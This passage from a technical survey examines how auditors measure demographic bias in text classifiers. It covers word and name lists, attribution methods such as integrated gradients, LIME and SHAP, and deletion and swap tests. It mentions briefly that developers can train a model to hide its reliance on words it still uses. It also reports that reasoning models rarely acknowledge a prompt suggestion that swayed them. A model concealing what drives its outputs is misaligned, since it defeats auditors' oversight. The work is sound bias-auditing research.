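The lists of Black and white surnames barely separate because they are almost identical. Each has 20 names, and they share 19, including Harris, Robinson and Jackson; Howard and Nelson each appear on only one list. The surnames came from census data, and Gaddis reports that only nine of the 1,000 most common American surnames belong mostly to Black people. Most of the surnames that are most common among Black Americans will therefore also be common among white Americans.

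High coherence doesn't make a list valid, though, because coherence measures how different two lists are. The "Caucasian" list consists of "caucasian" (twice), "white", "america" (twice) and "europe". It separates well from "asian", "asia" and "china", but it includes "america" as a white word, which is a problem for an audit that concerns Asian Americans. Lists of stereotypes can also separate well, since stereotypes about two groups can be very different. On a related measure, a pair of lists of supposed Black and white roles separated better than a pair of lists of first names. The Black roles were "slave", "musician", "runner", "criminal" and "homeless".

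Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the work at the University of Amsterdam without access to the original code. They again found that the female lists gave very different results and that the two surname lists hardly separated. They confirmed that results can change when the same words are paired differently, for example if "she" is paired with "father" instead of "he".

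The Amsterdam team reproduced one result only partly. In the original study, pairs of similar lists produced a less clear-cut direction in the Wikipedia embedding. The team found the same pattern for Wikipedia and for newspaper articles, but in the book reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed. They also couldn't match the original vocabulary sizes. For Wikipedia, they counted about 228,000 different words, compared with 547,000 in the original paper. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding that lists with the same label can produce different results.

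Both studies used word embeddings, not classifiers, so they bear on reliance scores only by analogy. A classifier might treat "widow" and "she" much more alike than an embedding does, or much less. The contents of the lists are a different matter, because an overlap between two lists causes trouble for any method. Suppose that an auditor averages the importance scores for each list of surnames, and that every name occurs equally often. The 19 shared names cancel out, which leaves

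Black score − white score = (importance of "Howard" − importance of "Nelson") ÷ 20

Even if those two names differed in importance by 0.10, the scores would differ by only 0.005. The auditor would find almost no racial difference, however biased the classifier was.

### Different signals of the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, provide evidence that is closer to classification. They asked three language models for advice about health, salaries and the law, and required either yes or no or a single number as the answer. They chose questions for which the user's race and gender should make no difference. Across 14.8 million prompts, they signalled the user's race in four ways, and did the same for gender with all of these except dialect:

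- A note above the question gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone.
- The question itself was in African American English, for example "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days."
- An earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or white user came before the question.
- A note stated the user's group explicitly, for example that the user was a Black male.

For every question, the researchers calculated how much each signal changed the answer compared with no signal. If two signals of the same group are interchangeable, they should change the answers to the same questions in the same way, and the correlation between the changes should be close to 1. The average correlations were these:

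| Signals of the same racial group | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of signal | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of signal | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.99 between lists of names, which had few names in common, can't show that the models were responding to race, because the correlation between the effects of Black names and white names was also about 0.99. Much of the change may come from putting a note with any name above the question. Across all the signals, the correlation was 0.98 between different races with the same kind of signal, but only 0.66 for the same race with different kinds.

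Because the two groups differed so little, the choice of signal could easily change which group seemed to do better. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least one signal favoured Black users while another favoured white users, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Gender signals also produced such reversals in eight of the nine.

They also estimated that an auditor who used a single signal would disagree with the majority of signals about the direction of the bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, and it may lean towards names because the comparison included three lists of them. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, whereas dialect did in six of the nine combinations. The differences between groups were also fairly small. OLMo2, the model with the largest differences for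 dialect, gave Black users outcomes between 8% lower and 8% higher than white users, depending on the task.

One reason for the inconsistency is that models often don't infer the intended group from names. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 was right for 99.3% of the users whose race the note stated. With names alone, it identified between 8.6% of the Black users and, with a list of highly distinctive names such as Jamarion and Tyquan, 35.6%. OLMo2 identified no Black users from their names.

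*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, reports that models asked what race a name suggested gave the intended answer every time. But a model may be able to identify the race "Tyrone" suggests and still not do so when the name appears in a note above a question about weight loss. Confirming that a model can decode the names therefore doesn't show that it does so during the task.

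Conversely, a model can respond to a group's language without identifying the group. OLMo2 never identified users who wrote in African American English as Black, but its answers changed more with the dialect than the other two models' answers did. This behaviour would disadvantage some Black users even if the model did not represent their race at all, and a list of names would not reveal it.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for treating signals as comparable. It tested six signals on seven models, and the average answers correlated between 0.91 and 0.96. But the differences between groups, which an auditor wants to know about, depended on the signal. Across 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race, the models treated groups differently in 20 when users stated their group in the prompt, but in one when the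 system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) contained the user's name.

For judgments about personal conflicts and essays on political issues, the difference between answers to Black and white users even reversed depending on whether earlier conversations or explicit statements signaled the user's race. A high correlation across all answers is still possible because most of the variation comes from the questions. For example, nearly everyone with chest pain should see a doctor, whatever the signal.

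None of these experiments used a lexicon to calculate a reliance score, but they show that it is risky to treat words that name a group, first names, and words that a group uses as interchangeable. An auditor who finds that a classifier does not rely on the word "Black" has learned little about how it treats someone called Jamarion, and even less about how it treats someone who writes in African American English.

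### Words with more than one meaning

Programs that search a text for listed words match spellings regardless of meaning, so a list of racial words will match "black coffee" and "white walls". "Old" matches "an old friend" and "a four-year-old", neither of which is about old age. If the search ignores capital letters, "young" in an age list will also match a doctor called Young. Antoniak and Mimno converted all their text to lower case because the published lists used capitals inconsistently, but doing so removes the best clue for telling a surname from an adjective.

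First names can be just as ambiguous. The lists that Tonneau and colleagues used include King, Major and Prince as names of Black men, and April, Dawn and Grant as names of white people. This caused no problem in their experiment because they inserted the names themselves. An auditor who searched résumés for the same names would also find "April 2019", "research grant" and "major in biology".

False matches pull a score towards the importance of the word's other meanings. If the score is the average importance of a word over all its matches, then

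measured score = *p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *o*

where *p* is the share of matches that refer to the group, *g* is the average importance of the word in those matches, and *o* is its average importance in the others. In the following invented example, an auditor compares how strongly a toxicity classifier relies on "black" and "Asian":

| | "black" | "Asian" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matches that refer to people | 30% | 95% |
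| Average importance in those matches | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average importance in other matches | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Measured score | 0.067 | 0.096 |

When the words refer to people, the classifier relies twice as much on "black" as on "Asian", but "Asian" ranks first in the measured scores. The ranking would be correct only if more than 45% of the matches for "black" referred to people. The auditor might wrongly conclude that Asian people, rather than Black people, are most at risk of having harmless comments removed.

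False matches can also make a score too high. Suppose a classifier sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. The word "old" has an importance of 0.30 when it describes food and 0.02 when it describes a person, and only one match in ten is about a person. The measured score is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.272. Nearly all of that comes from descriptions of food, so the score greatly overstates how much the classifier relies on age.

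Taking the largest importance score in each text, as Wang and colleagues do, can make this worse. In "An elderly waiter brought us old bread", the largest score would belong to "old", which describes the bread, and the result would leave out the classifier's response to "elderly".

An auditor can estimate how many matches refer to people by reading a random sample of them. If 30 out of 100 do, the true share is probably between about 21% and 39%, which is enough to show that there is a problem. Increasing the sample size would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, but the auditor can correct the score by calculating it only from matches that refer to people.

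### What else a first name signals

Most Black Americans don't have a distinctively Black name. In the New York records, Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children had a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Names like Ashley and Joshua were common in both groups. Nor does everyone with a "Black" name have a Black mother:

| Name | Share with Black mothers |
|---|---|
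| Latoya | 84% |
| Jamal | 80% |
| Leroy | 61% |
| Keisha | 56% |

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A few distinctive names may be enough to test whether a program treats people differently when their name sounds Black. But the list leaves out most of the people concerned if the audit is meant to show whether the program works as well for Black people as for white people. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that race as others perceive it is often the right thing to study for discrimination, but argues that systems also need to be tested on how well they perform on texts by and for people of different races.

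Names also carry information about social class. Gaddis compared DaQuan and Jabari. About 92% of the children with each name have Black mothers. However, 56.8% of the mothers who chose Jabari had at least some college education, compared with 12.8% of those who chose DaQuan. In a survey experiment with nearly 8,000 participants, people were less likely to recognise a name as Black if it was typical of educated Black mothers. A list of names that people readily identify as Black will therefore tend to over-represent poorer families.

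In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) asked more than 11,000 people in five surveys what education, income or class they associated with different names. On average, participants ranked Black names below white and Asian names, and Hispanic names lowest. In one survey, participants also learned what degree the person had, but they still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names. The gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

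Language models can make the same association, but to very different extents. In the *AgentFairBench* tests, one model rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while another, Qwen, rated none of them that way. A panel of people gave that rating to 56%. No model gave it to any white name. A difference between the two models' reliance on these names could therefore reflect how they treat race or how they treat poverty.

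Other researchers have defended the use of names. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names in their experiment. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, tested this use of names in an audit with a large number of them. Crabtree and colleagues cite that work as evidence that signals of class may not influence how people respond.

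These findings conflict less than they seem to, since people can associate a name with poverty without acting on it. But both experiments tested people, and a classifier may respond differently. An auditor would need to test the classifier itself, for example with DaQuan and Jabari, names that suggest different classes but the same race.

Names can also suggest a person's age. One list that Tonneau and colleagues used for Black women includes Bessie, Hattie and Mamie, which were fashionable generations ago, while another includes the more recent Jamya and Laniya. Wilbert appears both on one of their lists for Black men and on the WEAT list of old people's names. If a hiring program marks down an applicant called Wilbert, one auditor could report racial bias and another age bias, and the score alone would not show which was right.

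*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) provides ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and finds that the ratings vary widely even among names associated with the same race and gender.

Rarity is the hardest of these to see, because it depends on the text a model learned from. An and Rudinger found that, among 5,748 American first names, white names and male names were more likely to be a single token in BERT, which splits up rarer words. They then trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations, and put 686 names into the questions. For each name, they recorded which words in the wrong answers were most likely to mislead the model. For instance, "violent" might mislead it more often in a question about Nichelle than in one about Nancy.

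A simple method used these records to guess which of two groups a name belonged to, and it was right nearly every time. If the model had treated all names alike, the guesses would have been right about half the time. The method could distinguish Black women's names from white women's names even when every name was a single token, so race, or something correlated with it, mattered apart from token length. It could also distinguish short from long names within the same race and gender, so length mattered too. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

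An and Rudinger point out that the unfairness would remain even if token length were the main cause. The same is true if the cause is class or age. If a hiring program rejects Lakisha because her name is rare in its training text, or because it associates the name with poverty, she still loses the interview, and so do other women with names like hers. But an auditor who has tested only such names doesn't know whether the program would also reject a Black applicant called Ashley.

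## Scoring reliance from the importance of listed words

After choosing a suitable word list, an auditor works out how much each listed word contributed to a prediction. In the simplest classifiers, the auditor can read these contributions directly from the formula. In a neural network, the auditor has to estimate them, and different methods can give the same word very different scores.

### A classifier with visible weights

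A linear bag-of-words classifier ignores word order. It adds up learned word weights, like the lexicon for predicting a writer's age, but uses plain word counts:

log-odds = *b* + Σ *w*(word) × (number of times the word occurs)

where *b* is a constant. Log-odds are another way of expressing a probability *p*, with *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of 0 mean 50% and positive log-odds mean more than 50%.

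Suppose that such a classifier chooses between "nurse" and "physician", that *b* is 0, and that the text is "She assists a male surgeon on the ward." The weights are invented:

| Word | Weight towards "nurse" |
|---|---|
| assists | +1.0 |
| She | +0.8 |
| male | −0.8 |
| surgeon | −0.6 |
| ward | +0.4 |
| a, on, the | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.8, which gives "nurse" a probability of 0.69. "She" contributes exactly 0.8 to the log-odds, as it would in any other sentence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that people who work with linear models regularly inspect these products of weight and value to find out why a model made a prediction.

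The effect on the probability, however, varies between sentences. Here, removing "she" lowers the probability of "nurse" from 0.69 to 0.50. In a longer biography with log-odds of 4, removing it would lower the probability only from 0.98 to 0.96. Log-odds are therefore better for measuring what the classifier has learned about a word, and probabilities for measuring how much the word affected one person's result.

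Even exact weights can mislead an auditor who looks at one word at a time. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, warns of this problem when inputs are correlated, as "she" and "her" are. If the two words always occurred together, once each, weights of 0.8 and 0.4 would produce the same predictions as weights of 1.2 and 0, and training might produce either pair. A list with both words would give a total of 1.2 for either classifier. A list with only "her" would give 0.4 for one and 0 for the other, although both make the same prediction for every biography.

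### Estimating importance in a neural network

A neural network has no single weight for "she", because the effect of the word depends on the words around it. The methods below are all meant to produce scores comparable to the weights in the table. In the formulas, *f*(*x*) is the network's output for a text *x*, such as the log-odds of "nurse", and *x*ᵢ is the vector that represents token *i*.

The easiest numbers to obtain are attention weights, which the network calculates anyway. BERT and most current language models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens. The attention weight of token *i* on token *j* is the proportion that comes from *j*:

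αᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ ÷ √*d*) ÷ Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ ÷ √*d*)

where *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are vectors of length *d* that the network computes from the two tokens. Each layer has several sets of these weights, known as heads. To get one score per word, researchers can add up the weights across all heads and layers, a procedure that Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe.

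Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether "she" made "nurse" more or less likely. They are also hard to interpret in later layers, where the vector for "ward" contains information from "she". A high attention weight on "ward" may therefore partly reflect reliance on the pronoun.

Gradients are more closely connected to the output. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of the input numbers changes very slightly. BERT's standard version represents a token with 768 numbers, so each token has 768 gradients, which researchers usually reduce to one score with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares):

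importance of token *i* = ‖∂*f*(*x*) ÷ ∂*x*ᵢ‖

The norm is always positive, so, like attention, it doesn't show the direction of the effect. The mean of the 768 gradients keeps a sign, but large positive and negative values can cancel. Researchers also differ in which output they use. The survey defines the score with the probability, whereas *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses the logit, the network's raw score before conversion to a probability.

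A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, so it can miss a word's importance when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that equals *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a classifier that is certain of "nurse" because of the word "she" may have a gradient of almost zero for "she".

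Input times gradient multiplies each of the token's numbers by its gradient and adds up the products:

importance of token *i* = *x*ᵢ · ∂*f*(*x*) ÷ ∂*x*ᵢ

In a linear classifier this gives exactly the weight times the count, so it recovers the table above. It doesn't solve the levelling-off problem, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to solve it. The method begins with a neutral baseline *x*′, such as a text in which every vector is all zeros, and moves towards the real text in *m* small steps. It averages the gradients along the way:

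importance of token *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · (1 ÷ *m*) × Σₖ ∂*f*(*x*′ + (*k* ÷ *m*)(*x* − *x*′)) ÷ ∂*x*ᵢ, for *k* = 1 to *m*

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an importance of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the tokens add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline, a property called completeness.

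The scores depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero, but a baseline of zeros does not correspond to any real text, and a classifier may not treat it as neutral. Integrated gradients is also slow, because it needs 20 to 300 rounds of calculation. With Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, Wang and colleagues needed 1.8 seconds per text for integrated gradients and 0.24 seconds for input times gradient.

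LIME doesn't use the network's internal calculations at all. It works like this:

1. Make many copies of the text, with some of the words removed at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, usually giving more weight to copies that are close to the original.
4. Use the linear model's weights as importance scores.

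The scores can depend heavily on how many words the first step removes. Suppose that a biography contains "she" and "her", and that the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.5 if neither is. If each word is removed with probability *q*, and all copies count equally, the score for "she" is 0.4 × *q*. That score is 0.20 when half the words are removed, but only 0.04 when a tenth are. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes LIME as removing only a small fraction of the words, so it would make the pronouns look unimportant here.

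SHAP avoids that choice by considering every possible combination of words. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the winnings of a team among its players. The importance of a word *t* in a text with the set of words *T* is

*S*(*t*) = Σ [|*U*|! × (|*T*| − |*U*| − 1)! ÷ |*T*|!] × [*f*(*U* with *t*) − *f*(*U*)]

where the sum runs over every set *U* of words that leaves out *t*, and |*U*| is the number of words in it. This is equivalent to adding the words one at a time in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when *t* arrives. In the biography with two pronouns, whichever arrives first raises the probability by 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.2.

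A text of 20 words has more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. Kernel SHAP, a common version, does this by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. Both methods also give the classifier texts with words missing, such as "She a surgeon the ward". The training data may have contained nothing like these broken sentences, and the classifier's output on them can affect the scores.

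For a linear classifier, input times gradient, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and SHAP with absent words counted as zero give the same scores when *f* is the log-odds. They can disagree when words interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are 0, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values assign half to each. The paper calls the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". An auditor would face the same choice if a classifier responded to "she" only in texts that also mentioned children.

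### Turning word scores into a reliance score

The importance scores of the listed words in a text can be combined in several ways. In "She assists a male surgeon on the ward", the listed words are "she" and "male", each from a WEAT gender list. The linear classifier's scores are exact, so any disagreement in the table comes only from the combining rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
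| Sum | 0.8 − 0.8 | 0 |
| Mean | (0.8 − 0.8) ÷ 2 | 0 |
| Largest absolute value | the larger of 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of the total, ignoring signs | 1.6 ÷ 3.6 | 44% |
| Presence among the top *k* words, ignoring signs | "assists" ranks first, then "she" and "male" | No if *k* = 1, yes if *k* = 3 |

According to the sum and the mean, the classifier does not rely on gendered words here, but according to the share, it relies on them for almost half of its decision. Both results are correct because the scores measure different things. Removing both words would leave the probability of "nurse" at 0.69, so together they have no effect. But each has a large effect separately, and removing only "male" would raise the probability to 0.83.

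Wang and colleagues got similar results with different rules, but that doesn't rule out this problem, because they excluded any text that mentioned more than one of the groups they were comparing. A sentence with both "she" and "male" would not have been in their data.

The rules also respond differently to the number of listed words in a text. A biography with ten pronouns will usually have a larger sum than one with two, even if each pronoun matters equally. The mean corrects for this, but it can be low when one influential word appears with nine unimportant ones. The largest absolute value picks out the influential word but is sensitive to estimation errors, because each additional listed word is another chance for a badly overestimated score.

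The same cancellation can happen across texts. If "she" adds 0.5 in half of the texts and subtracts 0.5 in the other half, its average importance is zero. Averaging absolute values gives 0.5, but it also makes random errors look like reliance. For example, a word with no real effect and estimates of +0.05 and −0.05 gets an average of 0.05. Reporting both averages would reveal either problem.

When a model splits a word into pieces, the scores of the pieces need to be added up first to give a score for the whole word. If a model splits "Nancy" into "N" and "ancy", with scores of 0.1 and 0.2, the name has a total importance of 0.3. Taking the largest score among the pieces would give only 0.2, so names that the model splits would seem less important than names it keeps whole.

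### What share to expect by chance

A share of 44% sounds high, but two of the eight words in the sentence are listed, so they would get 25% if every word were equally important. Dividing one percentage by the other gives a more useful number:

relative share = share of importance ÷ share of words that are listed

Here it is 1.8, so the listed words have almost twice the importance of an average word in the sentence.

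Without this correction, a list gets a higher score simply because it matches more words. If a classifier gives equal importance to all 20 words of a text, and three of them are on a gender list and one is on an age list, the shares are 15% and 5%, but the relative share is 1 for both lists. An auditor who looked only at the shares might conclude that the classifier relies three times as much on gender as on age.

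Counting every word may still set the expected share too low, because words like "the" rarely matter to any classifier. If the auditor leaves "a", "on" and "the" out of the example, two of the remaining five words are listed, so the expected share is 40%, and 44% is barely above it.

Checking whether a listed word is among the top *k* words has a similar problem. If a text of 20 words contains two listed words, and a method ranks the words at random, at least one listed word will be in the top five 45% of the time. With two listed words in a text of 100, this falls to 10%. A classifier of short tweets could therefore appear to rely on gender much more often than a classifier of long biographies, even if neither relies on it.

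### Testing the methods against known answers

Importance scores are difficult to check because nobody knows the correct ones. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) therefore created a task in which they knew which words should matter. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle" and "They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling". A classifier then had to identify which version it was given. Apart from verb endings in the non-binary versions, only the gendered words differ, so importance should be concentrated on them.

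In a second, harder dataset, only the words that refer to the subject of the sentence are altered. The male version of the example becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt", and "Aunt" no longer helps identify the right answer.

Wilming and colleagues trained BERT in four ways, which differed in how much of the original model they allowed to change. They also tested BERT without any further training, and a small network with one attention layer that had learned only from these sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each model classified correctly:

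| Model | All gendered words altered | Only the subject's words altered |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT, new final layer only | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT, new final layer and new word vectors | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT, new final layer and adjusted word vectors | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT, new final layer and everything else adjusted | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

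They scored each explanation by its mass accuracy, the share of total importance that falls on the altered words. A perfect explanation scores 1. An explanation can also score highly if it gives all importance to only one of several altered words, since a model might need just one of them. Some importance would land on altered words by chance, so they included random scores for comparison.

Integrated gradients did better than the other explanation methods and the random scores for every version of BERT. LIME and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values using gradients, were also among the best. But most methods scored below 0.25 on the harder dataset, meaning they assigned more than three quarters of the importance to words that had not changed. A simple calculation of how strongly each word was associated with the correct answers did better than all the methods, without using the model.

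A word's importance score could be unstable. In one sentence, input times gradient gave high importance to "she" when the researchers had replaced BERT's word vectors, but to the name "Bella" when they had adjusted the whole model. Both models almost always identified which version of a sentence they were given, but an auditor using a list of pronouns could have reported high reliance for the first and low reliance for the second.

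Low mass accuracy doesn't prove that an explanation method is unfaithful. Wilming and colleagues tested whether importance falls on the words associated with the right answer, but a biased model may also use other words. If BERT learned from its original training text to associate kitchens with women, a faithful method should give some importance to "kitchen", but the benchmark would count this as an error. The results are consistent with this, since nearly all methods scored higher on the small network, which was trained only on the benchmark's text. But that network is also much simpler than BERT, which could make its predictions easier to explain.

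Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly. They masked the 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens that a method ranked as most important, and measured how much the prediction changed. If the ranking is faithful, masking the top tokens should have a large effect. These are their results for hate speech detection, where higher numbers are better:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4.5 | 10.3 |
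| Gradient, L2 norm | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 6.0 | 11.5 |

Integrated gradients performed best among these methods for both models, as in the gender task, but only with the mean. For input times gradient, the mean was better than the L2 norm for BERT and worse for Qwen3-4B, so a method that works well for one model may not work well for another. Masking, like LIME and SHAP, has the drawback that the model has to classify damaged texts. According to the survey, researchers agree little on which importance methods are faithful, or even on how to measure faithfulness.

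Developers can also train a model to show low importance on words that it still uses.

### Ranked words from a sexism classifier

Researchers can rank all the words a classifier has seen and look for group-naming words near the top, instead of starting with a fixed list. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, did this for a classifier that labels English and Spanish tweets as sexist or not. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on 90% of 6,920 tweets. It correctly labelled 77% of the English tweets and 79% of the Spanish ones in the rest.

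For each word, they averaged the absolute SHAP values across the tweets in which it occurred, counting only tweets that the classifier had correctly labelled as sexist. These words were among the top 20 in each language:

| English | Spanish |
|---|---|
| slut, women, girls, wife | masculino, mujeres, feminist, mujer, mach, sexual |

"Mujer" and "mujeres" mean "woman" and "women". "Mach" and "feminist" are probably the first pieces of words like "machista" ("sexist") and "feminista", so an auditor who looked for whole Spanish words would miss both. The top 50 words accounted for 40% of total importance in English and 45% in Spanish, but reaching 95% took far more words. These percentages count a rare word as much as a common one with the same average importance, so they don't show how much the classifier relies on the words in a typical tweet.

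Mohammadi and colleagues interpret the lists as evidence that the classifier responds to content related to sexism. That is plausible for "slut", which is an insult. But "women" names a group, and it appears in sexist tweets, complaints about sexism, and tweets about women's football. The word could have high importance because the classifier recognises sexist statements about women, or because the classifier tends to flag any tweet that mentions them.

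The ranking can't distinguish these possibilities. It leaves out the harmless tweets that the classifier wrongly labelled as sexist, which is where a tendency to flag the word "women" would do damage. Taking absolute values also removes the sign of each score, so a word could rank highly because it makes the "sexist" label less likely. An auditor would need to examine the signed scores for "women" in harmless tweets and compare them with the scores for "men".

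### Models that write out their reasoning

All these methods become harder to interpret when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If a model reads a job application and writes 300 words of reasoning followed by "reject", that final word depends on both the application and the reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, point out that each token in such a text depends on all the previous ones, which makes the calculation hard to break into separate parts. Wang and colleagues left reasoning models out of their study because they found that importance went mainly to the reasoning rather than to the original text.

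A low importance score for "she" in the application could therefore be misleading. The word might have little direct effect on the answer but a large effect on the reasoning that leads to it. In this invented example, the model writes only one sentence of reasoning, "The applicant may need time off for childcare", and each row of direct influences adds up to 1:

| | Influence of "she" | Influence of the rest of the application | Influence of the reasoning |
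|---|---|---|---|
| On the reasoning | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| On the answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

A method that measured only direct influence would give "she" a score of 0.05. The word's influence through the reasoning is 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.48, so its total influence is 0.53.

Walker and Ewetz developed a method that does this for reasoning of any length. They use an existing importance method to measure how much each sentence directly influences every later one, and put the results in a matrix *A*. The total influence along all possible paths is then

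*Y* = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. They tested the method on maths problems into which they had inserted irrelevant sentences, and measured how evenly the importance covered the relevant ones. It did better than counting only direct influence in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%.

Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero because signs can otherwise alternate and cancel along a path. This is a disadvantage for audits of bias, because an auditor can't tell from the total whether "she" made rejection more or less likely.

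Another approach is to estimate which parts of the reasoning affected the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each unit of reasoning influences what the model writes later, and reports that its scores were more faithful than those of alternative methods across four reasoning models. An auditor could use such scores to find the sentence that most influenced the answer and check whether it mentions the applicant's gender. Scores from one response are not enough, though, because the model may write different reasoning the next time it gets the same application.

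A text's wording may also show no sign of what decided the outcome. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Some prompts included a suggestion that the writer was, which lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 76.2% to 72.6% for Google's Gemma. In a sample of 500 responses from each model to prompts with the suggestion, the researchers found that 113 from DeepSeek and 4 from Gemma openly acknowledged it.

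To locate the suggestion's influence, Im and colleagues kept a written response fixed and compared the model's predictions for each next token with and without the suggestion. They trained a small extra network to adjust the model's internal vectors to turn one set of predictions into the other, then ranked the adjustments by importance using integrated gradients. Many of the most important adjustments were at words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author", or at punctuation marks, line breaks and spaces. In Gemma, the adjustments at 29.5% of the four-space indents ranked in the top 5%.

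The extra network reproduced only about half of the suggestion's effect on the DeepSeek model, so the rest may have been elsewhere. The experiment also tested a suggestion, not a word like "she". But if gender can influence a model in the same way, an auditor who added up the importance of every "she" and "her" in the application and the reasoning would miss any influence that passed through a line break.

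## Scoring reliance by deleting or swapping listed words

An auditor can also measure reliance by changing the listed words and running the classifier again. This requires no access to the classifier's internal calculations, so it works for one that a company offers only as an online service. Deciding what to put in place of the words is difficult because the result can depend on that choice.

### Deletion, masking and swaps

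If *f*(*x*) is the probability of a label such as "toxic" for a text *x*, the three basic scores are

deletion score of a word = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without that word)

joint deletion score = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without any of its listed words)

swap score = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with its listed words replaced by their counterparts)

Researchers call the method occlusion when they delete each word of a text in turn.

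Deleting words, like using LIME and SHAP, can give the classifier broken sentences. Some auditors therefore mask the word, replacing it with a special symbol for a hidden word. BERT's initial training on general text includes many such symbols, but Balkır and colleagues point out that its later training for a task like hate speech detection doesn't, so masked sentences are unfamiliar too. Swapping the word for another usually leaves an ordinary sentence.

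A word may have many possible counterparts. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They swapped each identity word for every other one on their list and averaged the changes:

gap(*x*) = mean of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all swapped versions *x*′

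For short, harmless comments and a list of 35 words, changing the identity word moved the probability by an average of 14 percentage points (a gap of 0.140).

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, made an all-male and an all-female version of real film reviews and compared the sentiment scores of the two versions. They report the average difference both with its sign and as an absolute value. Of 63 classifiers built on BERT and similar models, 57 showed a statistically significant difference. The male versions scored higher in 41 of these and the female versions in 16. With about 25,000 reviews in the test set, though, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant.

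### Masking at test time and retraining

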